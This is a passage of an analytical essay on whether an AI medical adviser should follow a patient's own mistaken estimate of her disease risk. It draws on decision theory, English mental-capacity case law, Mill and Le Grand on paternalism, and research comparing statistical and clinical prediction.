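| High-risk women who she thinks get a reading like hers | Low-risk women who she thinks get one | Chance that she is high-risk, after the reading | Her new risk belief | Her choice |
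|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 25% | 8% | Surveillance (A) |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 13% | Drug (B) |

In both cases she has taken the tool seriously and reasoned correctly. Under Savage's theory, she cannot justify ignoring the reading, but she must judge for herself how much to trust it.

Savage's theory fits poorly with Makins's argument because it excludes some common attitudes to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No set of utilities fits both preferences, and together they violate one of Savage's conditions. Buchak's theory drops that condition and keeps subjective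 probabilities, so it suits someone who wants to defer to both beliefs and risk attitudes. But neither theory implies that Ruth will be better off if she acts on a false belief. Both set standards for her reasoning without specifying how to measure her welfare.

### Judging welfare by beliefs or by outcomes

Economists disagree about that measure. Some judge a choice by the chooser's beliefs, and others by how things turn out. Suppose that 100 women exactly like Ruth refuse the drug, each believing that her risk is 5%, when the objective probability is 20%. Judged by her own belief, refusing gains each woman 1 point on average. But about 80 of them stay well and are 2 points better off than with the drug, while about 20 fall ill and are 18 points worse off. The group gains about 160 points and loses about 360, an average net loss of about 2 points per woman.

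Judging by people's own beliefs keeps the planner from imposing its opinions on them. It also fits the principle, which most economists accept, that a policy is better if everyone prefers it. But the economist Philippe Mongin showed that such agreement can be misleading when people agree on a choice only because their differences in belief and in values cancel out. He called this "spurious unanimity".

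Suppose a clinic must give two patients, Helen and Joan, the same treatment. Each has an objective risk of 20%, and the drug's side effects would take 3 points from each.

| | Chance of illness she believes | Points the drug saves her if she falls ill | B's advantage by her own belief | B's advantage at a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | 5% | 40 | −1 | +5 |
| Joan | 40% | 5 | −1 | −2 |

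Helen and Joan both ask for surveillance. Helen thinks illness is unlikely, while Joan thinks it is likely but that the drug would do little for her. If the clinic follows both requests, it gives up a total of 3 points across the two patients.

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler responded to this problem in a 2004 article, *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. They gave the example of two men who agree to a duel because each expects to win. They proposed that unanimous preferences should bind a planner only when people agree on the probabilities. A planner who follows this rule and is consistent in Savage's sense must use a weighted average of people's beliefs and a weighted sum of their utilities. With equal weights, the clinic would put the risk at 22.5% and choose the drug.

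These arguments concern decisions that bind several people at once, so they do not justify overriding Ruth in a decision that affects only her. If Helen and Joan could choose separately, Joan would be right to refuse. The arguments matter more to a developer setting a policy for millions of users, because even if every user wanted the chatbot to defer to her own risk belief, that would be weak evidence that the policy was good for them. The 2004 result also gives the calculated risk no special status, since the planner's probability is an average of what people believe, so someone who rejects patients' beliefs as the measure of their welfare still needs a reason to trust the tool.

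### When a false belief is a lack of capacity

Nearly everyone who favours deference makes an exception for patients who lack the mental capacity to decide. In English law, as the judge restated it in *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), a patient lacks capacity only if an impairment of the mind or brain makes her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use and weigh it, or communicate a decision.

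The researchers Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso, whose work has shaped how psychiatrists assess capacity, add a requirement they call appreciation, which means that the patient must recognise that the information applies to her. Ruth may understand that 20 in 100 women like her will get the disease and still think that she is not one of the women the tool describes. Appelbaum and Grisso count such a belief against capacity only if it grossly distorts reality, results from impaired thinking or emotion, and bears on the decision. Pointing to long-lived aunts may be weak reasoning, but people whose thinking is not impaired commonly reason this way.

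The leading English case on disbelief, *Re C*, concerned a 68-year-old man with schizophrenia who developed gangrene in his foot while living in a secure hospital. A surgeon put his chance of surviving without amputation at 15% at best. C refused the operation. According to *Capacity* (Wheeler, 2023), he was completely confident that he would survive with the help of God and the hospital's staff. A psychiatrist testified that C took in what the doctors told him without really believing it, and that it was unclear whether this was due to his illness or to ordinary conviction. The judge treated believing the information as one of three stages in making a decision. He found that C believed it "in his own way", and prohibited amputation without C's consent.

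Surgeons removed the dead tissue instead, and Wheeler writes that C probably lived for at least another ten years. One survivor does not prove a 15% estimate wrong. C's own psychiatrist thought he was incapable of deciding, but *The Right to Choose* notes that nobody had told her the smaller operation had reduced his risk. The judge thought her belief that C would soon die had influenced her view of his capacity. Anyone who is sure of a calculated risk could make the same error and treat disagreement with the number as a sign of incapacity.

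The 2005 Act replaced belief with the ability to use information, but a 2007 ruling led courts to go on treating belief as part of understanding. The Court of Appeal ended this in 2024, in the case of Sudiksha Thirumalesh, a 19-year-old with multi-organ failure. Her doctors told her she was dying, but she wanted a chance of experimental treatment abroad, to "die trying to live". A judge ruled that she lacked capacity because she did not believe them. After her death, the appeal judges set this ruling aside. They held that disbelief may indicate that a patient cannot understand or weigh information, but does not always do so. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, written by one of the barristers involved, reproduces the judgment at length. Its *Capacity, insight and professional cultures* (2025) describes a later case, *CT v Lambeth*, as a companion to this decision.

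Disbelief can still show that a patient lacks capacity. In *NHS Trust v T* (2004), a woman knew that she might die without a transfusion but believed that her blood was evil and would contaminate any healthy blood she received. No medical explanation could correct that belief, and the judge found her unable to use and weigh the information.

Most patients who misjudge their risk have made an ordinary mistake, such as misremembering a figure, relying on family history or doubting that the tool fits them. They keep the right to refuse, and the Act also requires all practicable steps to help them decide. For Ruth, those steps should include explaining the 20%. A chatbot that has seen a few messages cannot diagnose an impairment, but it can ask her what she thinks the reading means and why she thinks it does not apply to her.

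### Whom an AI adviser stands in for

A human doctor clearly acts for her patient, but it is less clear whom an AI system acts for. The philosopher Thoma calls this the "moral proxy problem" in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. An artificial agent might stand in for an individual, such as its user, or for someone who controls many such agents, such as a designer or regulator.

Thoma uses the example of an automated rescue centre to show why this matters. The centre can send its team to one accident and save one person for certain, or to another with a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But if the centre faces 100 such decisions, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average and has a better than 99.9% chance of saving more than 100. Thoma concludes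 that an agent acting for its designers or regulators should be neutral towards risk, whereas one acting for an individual should be able to match that person's caution.

The same contrast arises if Ruth accepts the 20% figure but refuses the drug because she likes to gamble. A developer with thousands of such users can be almost certain of an average loss of 2 points each. Ruth faces the gamble only once, and another user's good luck doesn't help her if she falls ill. In the rescue centre, by contrast, all the lives saved count towards the same goal. Thoma observes that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs. People can dispute whether the settings of a self-driving car are the user's choice, but under English law there is little doubt that medical treatment is the patient's. The case for acting on the individual's behalf is therefore stronger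 for a medical adviser than for most AI systems.

Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, offer two models for AI agents that act with little supervision. A proxy agent represents its user and copies her attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is a means to good outcomes whose developer fixes or limits the risks it takes. In their example, two people choose between a mediocre restaurant with a guaranteed table and a much better one with a 50% chance of a table. One takes the chance and the other prefers the guaranteed table, so their proxies should book different restaurants.

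The diners agree on the 50%, however, and Thoma likewise focuses on agents that can assign precise probabilities of their own. The case for a proxy therefore covers attitudes to risk but not beliefs about how large the risk is. Human proxies work in much the same way. A financial adviser asks how much risk a client can tolerate, but she does not adopt the client's forecast that a share will double in price. A medical AI built on this model would combine Ruth's values, and any taste for gambling she endorses, with the best available estimate of her risk.

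Clatterbuck and colleagues note that chatbots mostly provide information that people use to make their own plans. Ruth's chatbot goes a little further when it drafts a message to her doctor. As her proxy, it can write that she has decided against the drug, since that is her decision. It can add that she believes her risk is about 5%, so the doctor can respond. But if it writes that her risk is about 5%, it is itself giving the doctor a medical estimate, with no evidence beyond her word.

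## The case for advising by the calculated risk

The case for advising by the calculated risk is that the patient should supply the goals and the adviser should supply the probabilities. If Ruth's risk is 20%, an adviser that uses her own estimate of 5% fails to serve the goals she gave it.

Advice based on Ruth's belief would also be of little use to her, because she has already worked out what follows from a 5% risk. An adviser that adopts her number can only check her reasoning and repeat her opinion, which would then appear to have the support of a second source.

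All this assumes that the calculated risk is nearer the truth than the patient's belief, which has to be shown for each tool.

### Ends and means

In *Government paternalism*, Le Grand and New (2015) call an intervention paternalistic if it aims both to address a person's failure of judgement and to further that person's own good. They think only means-related paternalism, which accepts a person's ends and corrects mistakes in how she pursues them, can be justified. They reject ends-related paternalism, which replaces her idea of a good life with someone else's, because evidence can show that a choice will not achieve what she wants but cannot refute her values. An adviser who tells Ruth that her risk is 20% is correcting her means, whereas telling her she should mind the side effects less would question her ends.

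The two are harder to separate than this suggests. In *Future Imperfect*, Le Grand (2018) discusses Jane, an 18-year-old buying cigarettes. She may know the risk of lung cancer perfectly well and still be unable to imagine having it at 65. Her mistake is then about how bad the outcome would be. Ruth's utilities are also partly forecasts of what an outcome would be like. If untreated illness would leave her at 20 points rather than the 50 she expects, the drug is better by half a point even at a 5% risk. But an adviser has much weaker grounds for correcting her here, because no risk tool calculates how she would experience an illness. The adviser can at most tell her how people with the disease describe it. Le Grand also acknowledges a contrary view, that people can misjudge their ends and that this sometimes justifies correcting those too.

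### Mill's objection

Mill's argument against interfering with people for their own good rested partly on the claim that ordinary people understand their own circumstances far better than anyone else can. Interference, he wrote, has to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong and which outsiders are likely to misapply to individual cases even when they are right. Risk tools can go wrong in both ways. His argument is strongest when applied to a patient's goals, because Ruth knows better than anyone how the side effects would affect her daily life. It is weaker when applied to her chance of developing a disease over ten years, because nothing in her daily life would feel different if that chance were 20% rather than 5%.

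Mill had a second argument, which holds even if the outsider knows better. He thought that letting others constrain a person is a far greater evil than any errors she makes against advice and warning. This argument counts only against compulsion. Mill was happy for others to offer a person considerations and exhortations, and even to force these on her attention, as long as she remained "the final judge". A chatbot can therefore bluntly disagree with Ruth without doing anything Mill objected to.

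Mill did allow force in one case that looks like correcting a mistaken belief. If a man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. But Mill allowed this only when the harm is certain. When there is just a risk of harm, nobody else can judge whether the man's reason for crossing justifies it, so others should do no more than warn him, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to reflect. Ruth faces a 20% risk over ten years, so there is plenty of time to warn her.

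### Correcting, recommending and restricting

An adviser that disagrees with a patient's belief can correct the belief and then accept her choice, or it can keep recommending against the choice. A third option is for the adviser, or someone with more power, to restrict what she may choose. The argument from goals and probabilities supports these three responses to very different degrees.

Le Grand says that if Jane underestimates the risk of smoking, a government agency should give her the right information, or easy access to it, and then let her decide. He expects even extreme anti-paternalists to accept this. He thinks it would be unjustified to stop her buying cigarettes, or make it harder, merely because she is badly informed.

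It is harder to judge whether the adviser should keep recommending the drug, because that depends on why the patient still refuses. If Ruth now accepts the 20% figure and refuses because of the side effects, the adviser has nothing left to correct and should stop. If she understands the figure but still believes her risk is 5%, the adviser has good reason to stand by its estimate, because she adds no evidence by repeating her belief. It can explain that the drug looks better for someone with her aims, and why her aunts' long lives change the estimate little, if that is so. But a third or fourth reminder gives her no new evidence and can work only by wearing her down. The argument therefore supports maintaining the recommendation under pressure, but repeating it only when she asks or when something changes.

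A patient can also ask for more persistence than this. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper on building AI that actively helps people to flourish, distinguishes "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". Guidance is consented when users authorise a system to help align their immediate actions with their own higher-order goals, and imposed when someone else defines or enforces the goals. If Ruth had told the chatbot last year to argue with her whenever she was about to skip a treatment on a hunch, she would have authorised its persistence now.

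The argument does not justify restricting patients' choices, and correcting their beliefs about risk weakens the case for doing so. Suppose that 100 women refuse the drug and each has a 20% risk. Sixty refuse because they believe the risk is 5%, and they would gain 2 points from the drug. The other forty refuse because the side effects would take away 5 points, leaving them 1 point worse off overall. Suppose correction persuades 45 of the 60, though how often it works in practice is a separate question.

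| | Refuse because of a mistaken belief | Refuse because of their values | Effect of imposing the drug on all who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 60 | 40 | +80 points |
| After correction | 15 | 40 | −10 points |

Making all these women take the drug would do more good than harm before anyone has informed them, but more harm than good afterwards, because most of those who still refuse have reasons that the 20% figure does not address. A planner that sees only their refusals would not notice this change.

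Le Grand does accept stronger measures when a person's reasoning is at fault and better information would not fix it. He and New list four such failures: limited technical ability, limited experience or imagination, limited willpower and limited objectivity. Even then, the agency might prefer a tax or a permit to a ban out of concern for autonomy. Ruth's reliance on her aunts could reflect a lack of objectivity or a sensible doubt about whether the tool fits her, and a chatbot can hardly tell which. In *Some challenges to the new paternalism*, Le Grand (2020) also discusses the objection that a government's own failures may hurt people as much as the errors it set out to correct. The same objection applies to an AI developer.

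The argument doesn't support refusing to write Ruth's message to her doctor, even though refusing would be a small restriction. The chatbot can tell her plainly that it disagrees and then write the message.

### Statistical prediction and expert judgement

The division of labour gives the probabilities to the adviser, and there is a long line of research behind that. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied men who came before the Illinois parole board. He gave each man one point for every favourable factor out of 21, such as having held a job, and predicted success for those with ten or more. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, sets his results beside those of two prison psychiatrists:

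| | Correct among men predicted to keep parole | Correct among men predicted to violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also mark a man as uncertain, while the score made a prediction for everyone.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected this and about a dozen similar studies in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He concluded that when experts and a formula have the same data and only a few outcomes are possible, the formula does at least as well. Later reviews have mostly agreed with him. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. Mechanical methods did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the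 analysis, and experts did substantially better in only a small minority. In a 2006 review of 48 predictions that Recht describes, statistics did better in 52%, the two were about equal in 38%, and the clinician did better in 10%.

Ruth might reply that she knows things that the tool leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will put the chance near zero. Meehl accepted that experts can spot such cases, but insisted on counting how often they are right when they think they have spotted one. The results have been discouraging. In a 1989 review that Manski and Sheshinski quote, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl compared experts who had both interviews and test scores with a formula that had only the scores. The experts still predicted no better than the formula, and the extra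 information often did nothing to narrow the formula's lead. The reviewers attributed this to a poor grasp of the logic of prediction.

Recht thinks the result is nearly true by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average success. Take 100 patients with identical records, 20 of whom will fall ill. A rule that predicts "no illness" for all of them is right 80 times. A doctor who instead predicts illness for 20 of them does better only if more than 10 of those 20 fall ill. If she picks the 20 at random, she is right 68 times on average.

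How often that is depends on the stakes. In the earlier example of women with a calculated risk of 20%, a quarter had an actual risk of 5% and gained 1 point by refusing the drug, while the rest had an actual risk of 25% and lost 3. Refusals help this group on balance only if more than three-quarters of the women who refuse are low-risk. If refusals were unrelated to actual risk, only a quarter of those women would be low-risk.

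Some people reject the comparison on the grounds that every patient is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of a group of young offenders reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. Ten years later, the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered the medical version of this argument. He wrote that if patients were really unique, clinicians could not learn from their past patients either, yet they rely on those patients, sometimes only two or three of them. Ruth is also reasoning from other people to herself, because her confidence comes from a handful of aunts, a much smaller sample than the tool's.

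Manski and Sheshinski accept that this research makes it hard to believe clinicians judge risks accurately, but they give two reasons why it does not show that following guidelines is better than leaving clinicians to decide. One is that the studies compare predictions, whereas a good decision depends on expected utility, which includes what the patient values. This is a reason not to require clinicians to follow guidelines, but it gives little reason to object to an adviser that takes the utilities from the patient and supplies only the risk.

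Their other reply, which is more awkward for the adviser, is that most of the studies asked for a yes-or-no prediction. If a doctor minds both kinds of error equally, "no" means only that she puts the chance of illness below 50%. A doctor who thinks Ruth's risk is 5% and one who thinks it is 40% would both say no and score the same. But Ruth's threshold is 10%, so the first should leave her on surveillance and the second should offer the drug. A formula can therefore outscore doctors in these studies without being any better at judging whether a patient's risk is above or below a low threshold, and many decisions about preventive treatment depend on that judgement.

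Newer models raise a further difficulty. Doctors order tests and arrange monitoring when something worries them, and the records of those actions become data for the model. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) shows formally that such records can improve a model's predictions without adding anything to what the clinician had already concluded. A model that predicts well from hospital records may therefore depend partly on the judgement of the clinicians it seems to outperform, and it might do worse for someone like Ruth, who is typing at home before any doctor has reacted to her symptoms.

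All of this evidence concerns clinicians, so, like the warfarin studies, it doesn't show how well patients would do. Patients have seen far fewer cases, but they know things about themselves that never reach a medical record. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that when the person deciding has private information, the most informative signal in principle combines it with the model's prediction. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl found that experts combine the two badly. That is a reason for the adviser to ask Ruth about her aunts and combine her answers with the calculated risk, rather than leaving that to her, where it has data on what such relatives imply about her risk.

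### When a patient has reason to hand over the decision

The patient must also decide how far to trust an AI when she is unsure both what it believes and what it is trying to achieve. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, analyse when it is rational to let such a system choose. They consider its accuracy, how closely its values match the person's, and its reach, meaning the options it has that the person lacks.

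They begin with a very demanding standard. A person "values" an AI if, for every possible decision, she expects its choice to turn out at least as well for her as any option she could pick herself. An earlier theorem by Kevin Dorst and colleagues covers the case where the two have the same values. She values the AI in this sense if and only if she totally trusts it, which means that

E[X | the AI's expectation of X is at least t] ≥ t

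for every quantity X and every number t, where E is her own expectation. Suppose Ruth learns only that the AI puts her risk at 20% or more. If she totally trusts it, her own estimate must then be at least 20%. It may be higher, since total trust lets her think the AI too timid, but it can't be lower.

Ruth does not trust the AI this much. In the earlier example, she thought there was a 10% chance that she was a high-risk woman. A 20% reading moved her estimate of her own risk to 8% or 13%, depending on how well she thought the tool told the two groups apart, and both are below 20%. So there must be some decisions she would rather make herself, such as whether to take a different drug with a threshold of 15%.

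She may still have good reason to let the AI make this decision. Suppose she can do so before seeing any reading, and the AI will give her the drug if her reading is 20% and surveillance otherwise.

| Her view of the tool | Chance she gives to a 20% reading | Her risk belief after one | Value of the drug to her then | Expected value of handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of high-risk and 25% of low-risk women get one | 30% | 8% | −0.4 | −0.12 |
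| 90% of high-risk and 10% of low-risk women get one | 18% | 13% | +0.6 | +0.11 |

In the second row, she disagrees with the AI's number but should still let it choose, because 13% and 20% are on the same side of her threshold.

The AI's aims also matter. Suppose Ruth suspects the AI might push the drug on everyone, whatever their reading. By her own judgement, that would leave her 1 point worse off on average, so in the second row she should make the decision herself if she thinks the chance of this is more than about one in ten.

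Herrmann and colleagues prove that if an AI's values may differ from a patient's, the two must be almost perfectly aligned for her to rely on it for every possible decision. If she learned exactly what the AI believed and wanted, she would have to adopt its preferences between any two options. They add that in practice it is enough if the AI's mistakes are expected to harm her less than her own would, over the decisions she is likely to face.

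One of their examples shows the trade-off. A box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and Alice may choose whether to open it. If she always opens it, she makes 2 on average. Bob can first learn one of the two amounts that the box does not contain. If he wanted what Alice wants, letting him decide would make her 2.33 on average. But he values every payoff at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, and she doesn't know which. Letting him decide would therefore make her only 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself, even though he is better informed.

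These results assume that the person and the AI both maximise expected utility and revise their beliefs correctly, which Herrmann and colleagues say is rarely true, particularly of neural networks. They suggest that people could also learn whom to trust by trial and error, but would be less able to as the stakes rise. Ruth has little chance to learn this way, because she makes this choice once and may wait ten years for the result.

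She can also hear the AI's estimate and then decide for herself, an option the comparison leaves out. If she uses the estimate well, this is never worse than handing over the decision. In the second row of the table, she would take the drug after a 20% reading and gain the same 0.11, and in the first row she would refuse it and lose nothing. Handing over the decision is better only for a patient who expects to misuse the estimate, perhaps because she is frightened, exhausted or bad with percentages.

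Every expectation in this analysis is the patient's own, including her opinion of the tool. If women with Ruth's reading do have a 20% risk, in the first row she turns down a choice that would leave her 2 points better off. The most direct way to change her decision is to show her the tool's record, starting with how many of the women it placed at 20% later fell ill.

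## The case for sorting patients by what the adviser can observe

An adviser can follow patients' own choices in groups that tend to choose well and recommend a treatment in groups that don't. For each group with the same observed covariates, it would compare following the patient's choice, recommending surveillance (A) and recommending the drug (B), and adopt whichever leaves the group best off on average.

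The argument rests on one feature of the welfare calculation. If one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's, average welfare is a weighted sum over groups:

average welfare = Σ (share of patients in group x) × (average welfare in group x)

Changing the policy for one group changes only that group's term. As Manski and Sheshinski point out, a planner who can vary its policy with x therefore does best by solving the problem separately for each group. Deferring to every patient and recommending surveillance to every patient are both special cases of a group-by-group policy, so a planner who knows what works in each group cannot do worse by sorting patients.

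Suppose a clinic has equal numbers of returning and new patients. In each group, as in the earlier example of 100 patients, 80% have a 5% risk, 20% have a 25% risk, and the tool estimates 9% for everyone. Returning patients choose correctly 90% of the time and new patients 50%. The table shows each policy's gain compared with putting everyone under surveillance, assuming patients accept the recommendations they get.

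| Policy | Returning patients (q = 0.9) | New patients (q = 0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend surveillance to all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommend the drug to all | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Follow all patients | +0.46 | −0.10 | +0.18 |
| Follow returning patients, recommend surveillance to new ones | +0.46 | 0 | +0.23 |

If only half of the new patients accept the recommendation, sorting still gains 0.205 on average, more than following everyone.

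An adviser may have reason to sort patients even if they all judge equally well. Suppose 80% of patients at each reading choose correctly. Deferring to patients with a 9% reading gains 0.32 points over surveillance. Deferring to women with Ruth's 20% reading loses 0.25 points compared with the drug, because most of the mistakes in this group are high-risk women refusing it. The adviser should then defer to patients with the lower reading and recommend the drug to those with the higher one.

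### When a group's choices are worth following

It makes sense to follow a group if the patients in it who choose the drug are better off with it, on average, and those who refuse it are better off without it. With Ruth's utilities, the average risk must be above 10% among those who choose the drug and below 10% among those who refuse. For patients with the 9% reading, these averages depend on q:

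| Share choosing correctly (q) | Average risk of those who choose the drug | Average risk of those who refuse it | Gain from following them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 18.8% | 5.5% | +0.46 |
| 0.57 | 10.0% | 8.2% | 0 |
| 0.55 | 9.7% | 8.4% | −0.03 |
| 0.50 | 9.0% | 9.0% | −0.10 |

When q is 0.55, patients who choose the drug are slightly more likely to fall ill than those who refuse it, but their average risk is still below the threshold.

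Ida, Ishihara and colleagues (2022), in *Choosing Who Chooses*, tested this kind of sorting in a randomised trial on electricity use. A Japanese programme paid households to use less power on summer afternoons. Each household added to the programme's costs, so including it was worthwhile only if it saved enough power. The researchers enrolled some of the 3,870 households, excluded others and let the rest decide. They then looked for the best way to assign households to these three options based on income, past electricity use and a few other characteristics.

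| Policy | Gain per household (yen) |
|---|---|
| Enrol everyone | 121 |
| Let everyone choose | 181 |
| Enrol or exclude, depending on characteristics | 388 |
| Enrol, exclude or let choose, depending on characteristics | 551 |

The best policy enrolled 31% of households, excluded 24% and let 45% choose. Among the households given a choice, enrolling one that wanted to join gained 2,033 yen on average, while enrolling one that didn't want to join would have lost 818 yen. Among the excluded households, those that wanted to join would have lost 2,012 yen each.

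These figures measure the benefit to society, so a household's decision to join for the money could still count as a bad choice. A medical adviser aims at the patient's own welfare, so it doesn't face this conflict between private and social benefit, but the patient can still make mistakes.

Elsewhere, people's choices have been a poor guide to who gains most. *Mind the Gap* (2023) examined who signed up for reminders to recertify for benefits. Better-off households were somewhat more likely to enrol, although they gained less from the reminders.

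### Patients an algorithm cannot tell apart

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, developed a method for deciding when to rely on a doctor. They studied 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with acute bleeding in the gut. Doctors admitted 86% of them, but only about 42% needed urgent treatment for the bleeding, died within 30 days or returned to hospital after being sent home.

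Admitting everyone who scored above 2 on the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score based on nine characteristics, would have been right for 66% of patients, while the doctors were right for 55%. But the score would have identified 97% of those who needed admission, compared with 99% for the doctors.

Such averages do not reveal whether doctors know something that the score misses. To find out, the researchers looked for patients whom no algorithm of a given kind could separate. They call a subset S of patients α-indistinguishable if

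|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α for every algorithm f of that kind

where X is the patient's recorded characteristics, Y is whether one of the bad outcomes occurred, and α is a small number. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, so within such a subset every algorithm's predictions are at most weakly related to what happens. If the doctors' decisions still track the outcomes there, the doctors are adding something that the algorithms lack. For algorithms that give yes-or-no answers, the researchers prove that this must be so whenever the covariance between decisions and outcomes is larger than √(α/2).

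Grouping patients with identical records produced 669 groups, most with only a few people. The researchers instead formed seven subsets that short decision trees, with at most three questions about a patient, could not usefully divide. Doctors' decisions were still associated with outcomes within these subsets. However, adding the doctors' judgement for every patient did not significantly reduce the average prediction error, so any benefit had to come from using it for only some patients.

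For each subset, a hospital can admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the doctor. Three options for each of seven subsets give 3⁷ = 2,187 policies. In the highest-risk subset, where the predicted chance of a bad outcome was at least 90%, the doctors had admitted every patient. Admitting this subset automatically and leaving everyone else to the doctors automated 7.6% of decisions, with exactly the same error rates as the doctors alone.

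Another policy left one subset to the doctors and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who did not need admission, while the doctors admitted 77.0%. But it admitted only 97.4% of those who did need admission, below the guideline minimum of 99%. Which policy is better depends on how much worse it is to send home a patient who needs care than to admit one who does not.

### Passing decisions between people and machines

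In a related approach called learning to defer, a system learns to pass cases to a person when the person is likely to do better. Alur and colleagues note that researchers in this area generally take the algorithm as given or train it to complement a particular model of human decisions. Their own method is designed to find what a person can add to any algorithm of a given kind.

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies the reverse case, in which a person decides when to hand a decision to a machine. The person and the machine have access to different features of each situation, and the person hands over the kinds of situation where she expects the machine to do better. The designer should therefore build the machine for the cases people will give it.

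In one example from Greenwood and colleagues, there are 16 equally likely situations, and the right action in each is a number. A person can recognise four of them, where the number is always 40, so she handles those herself and hands the other 12 to a machine. The pair's average squared error is 54.5 when the machine is designed for all 16 situations, and about 5.3 when it is designed for only the 12 she hands over. Greenwood and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much worse the result can be when the design ignores which cases people hand over. They also prove that finding the best design is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

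The same effect could change a chatbot's advice. Suppose 200 women have Ruth's 20% reading, but 150 of them have a 25% risk and 50 have a 5% risk. If 135 of the high-risk women have already decided to take the drug, and only the remaining 65 women ask the chatbot, the average risk among those who ask is 9.6%. That is just below Ruth's threshold, so if the chatbot gives them all the same recommendation, the best one is surveillance.

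The hospital study and learning to defer route decisions between an algorithm and a clinician or other expert, while the work on delegates concerns a machine and its user. None of this research tests whether to follow a patient's belief about her own risk, and applying it to that question would require several changes:

- **What the adviser records.** A doctor's decision to admit someone can serve as a prediction. Ruth's refusal cannot, because it may reflect her values or her attitude to risk. The adviser has to ask for her risk belief, preferably before it shows her the tool's reading.
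- **How long it waits.** The hospital study needed 30 days of follow-up. Ruth's risk covers ten years.
- **Whom it evaluates.** A doctor makes many similar decisions, but Ruth makes this one once. The adviser can learn only how well patients like her judge their risk.
- **What it can do.** A hospital can admit a whole subset automatically, whereas a chatbot can only recommend.

With these changes, the test applies here too. The adviser would ask many women with the same reading how likely they think they are to get the disease, and check years later whether those who gave higher figures fell ill more often. It could then combine the reading with a woman's own estimate instead of choosing between them. Suppose patients with the 9% reading choose correctly 90% of the time and share Ruth's threshold. The adviser could tell a woman who thinks her risk is below 10% that 5.5% of women with her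 reading and that belief fall ill.

### Unequal deference

Sorting means two women can tell a chatbot the same thing and get different answers. Manski and colleagues defend such differences in their work on race and clinical prediction. On their utilitarian view, patients with the same observed covariates should get the same care, and patients with different covariates should get different care if that is best for each group. In the clinic example, following everyone for the sake of equality would leave each new patient 0.10 points worse off without benefiting returning patients.

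This defence counts only health and side effects, not the value patients may place on choosing for themselves. Some people may also dislike unequal treatment in itself. Manski and colleagues describe a strongly disparity-averse person, who would rather everyone had the worse treatment than that only some had the better one. That person can accept the arithmetic and still reject sorting. But a concern for equality need not rule out sorting. In the electricity trial, Ida and colleagues found that sorting also did better than targeting without choice under welfare measures that balance equity against efficiency.

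A more practical worry is that the planner may misjudge how well a group chooses. Manski and colleagues accept that differences in care may be unjustified when clinicians act on imperfect knowledge. They cite research suggesting that clinicians judge pain and heart risk less accurately in Black patients than in white patients. A planner's estimates could likewise be less accurate for some groups.

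### Race and education as stand-ins for competence

Manski and colleagues argue that patients of all races benefit when risk tools use race to improve predictions. Two critics, Jones and Cerdeña, told The EDU Ledger that the practice lends legitimacy to the concept of race (*A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*). Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023) write in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* that algorithms using race as a proxy for biology have led to unjust and harmful treatment. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues report in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* that the benefit of using race in decisions about diabetes is modest, as it was for heart disease and cancer.

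That dispute is about using race to predict illness. Using race or education to predict whose judgement deserves deference is harder to defend. The welfare formula would allow it, because any covariate that predicts q can improve the total. But deciding who chose correctly requires assumptions about each patient's risk and values, whereas who fell ill can eventually be checked in records.

The US breast cancer tool shows how those assumptions could fail. According to Manski and Sheshinski, the original model behind it used data on white women, and scientists later adapted it for a wider population. A Black woman would have had good reason to doubt the original model's estimate of her risk. A planner who treated that estimate as correct would have mistaken her doubt for poor judgement and deferred less to women like her.

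A chatbot can also ask a patient to explain the reading in her own words, which is a more direct measure than her education. Suppose that patients who left school early choose correctly 50% of the time overall. The third who can explain the reading choose correctly 90% of the time, and the rest 30%. An adviser that sorted patients by schooling would defer to none of this group. One that sorted them by their explanations would defer to a third and gain about 0.15 points per patient across the whole group. Manski and colleagues make a similar point about race, which no longer improves predictions of kidney function in newer formulas that include a blood marker called cystatin.

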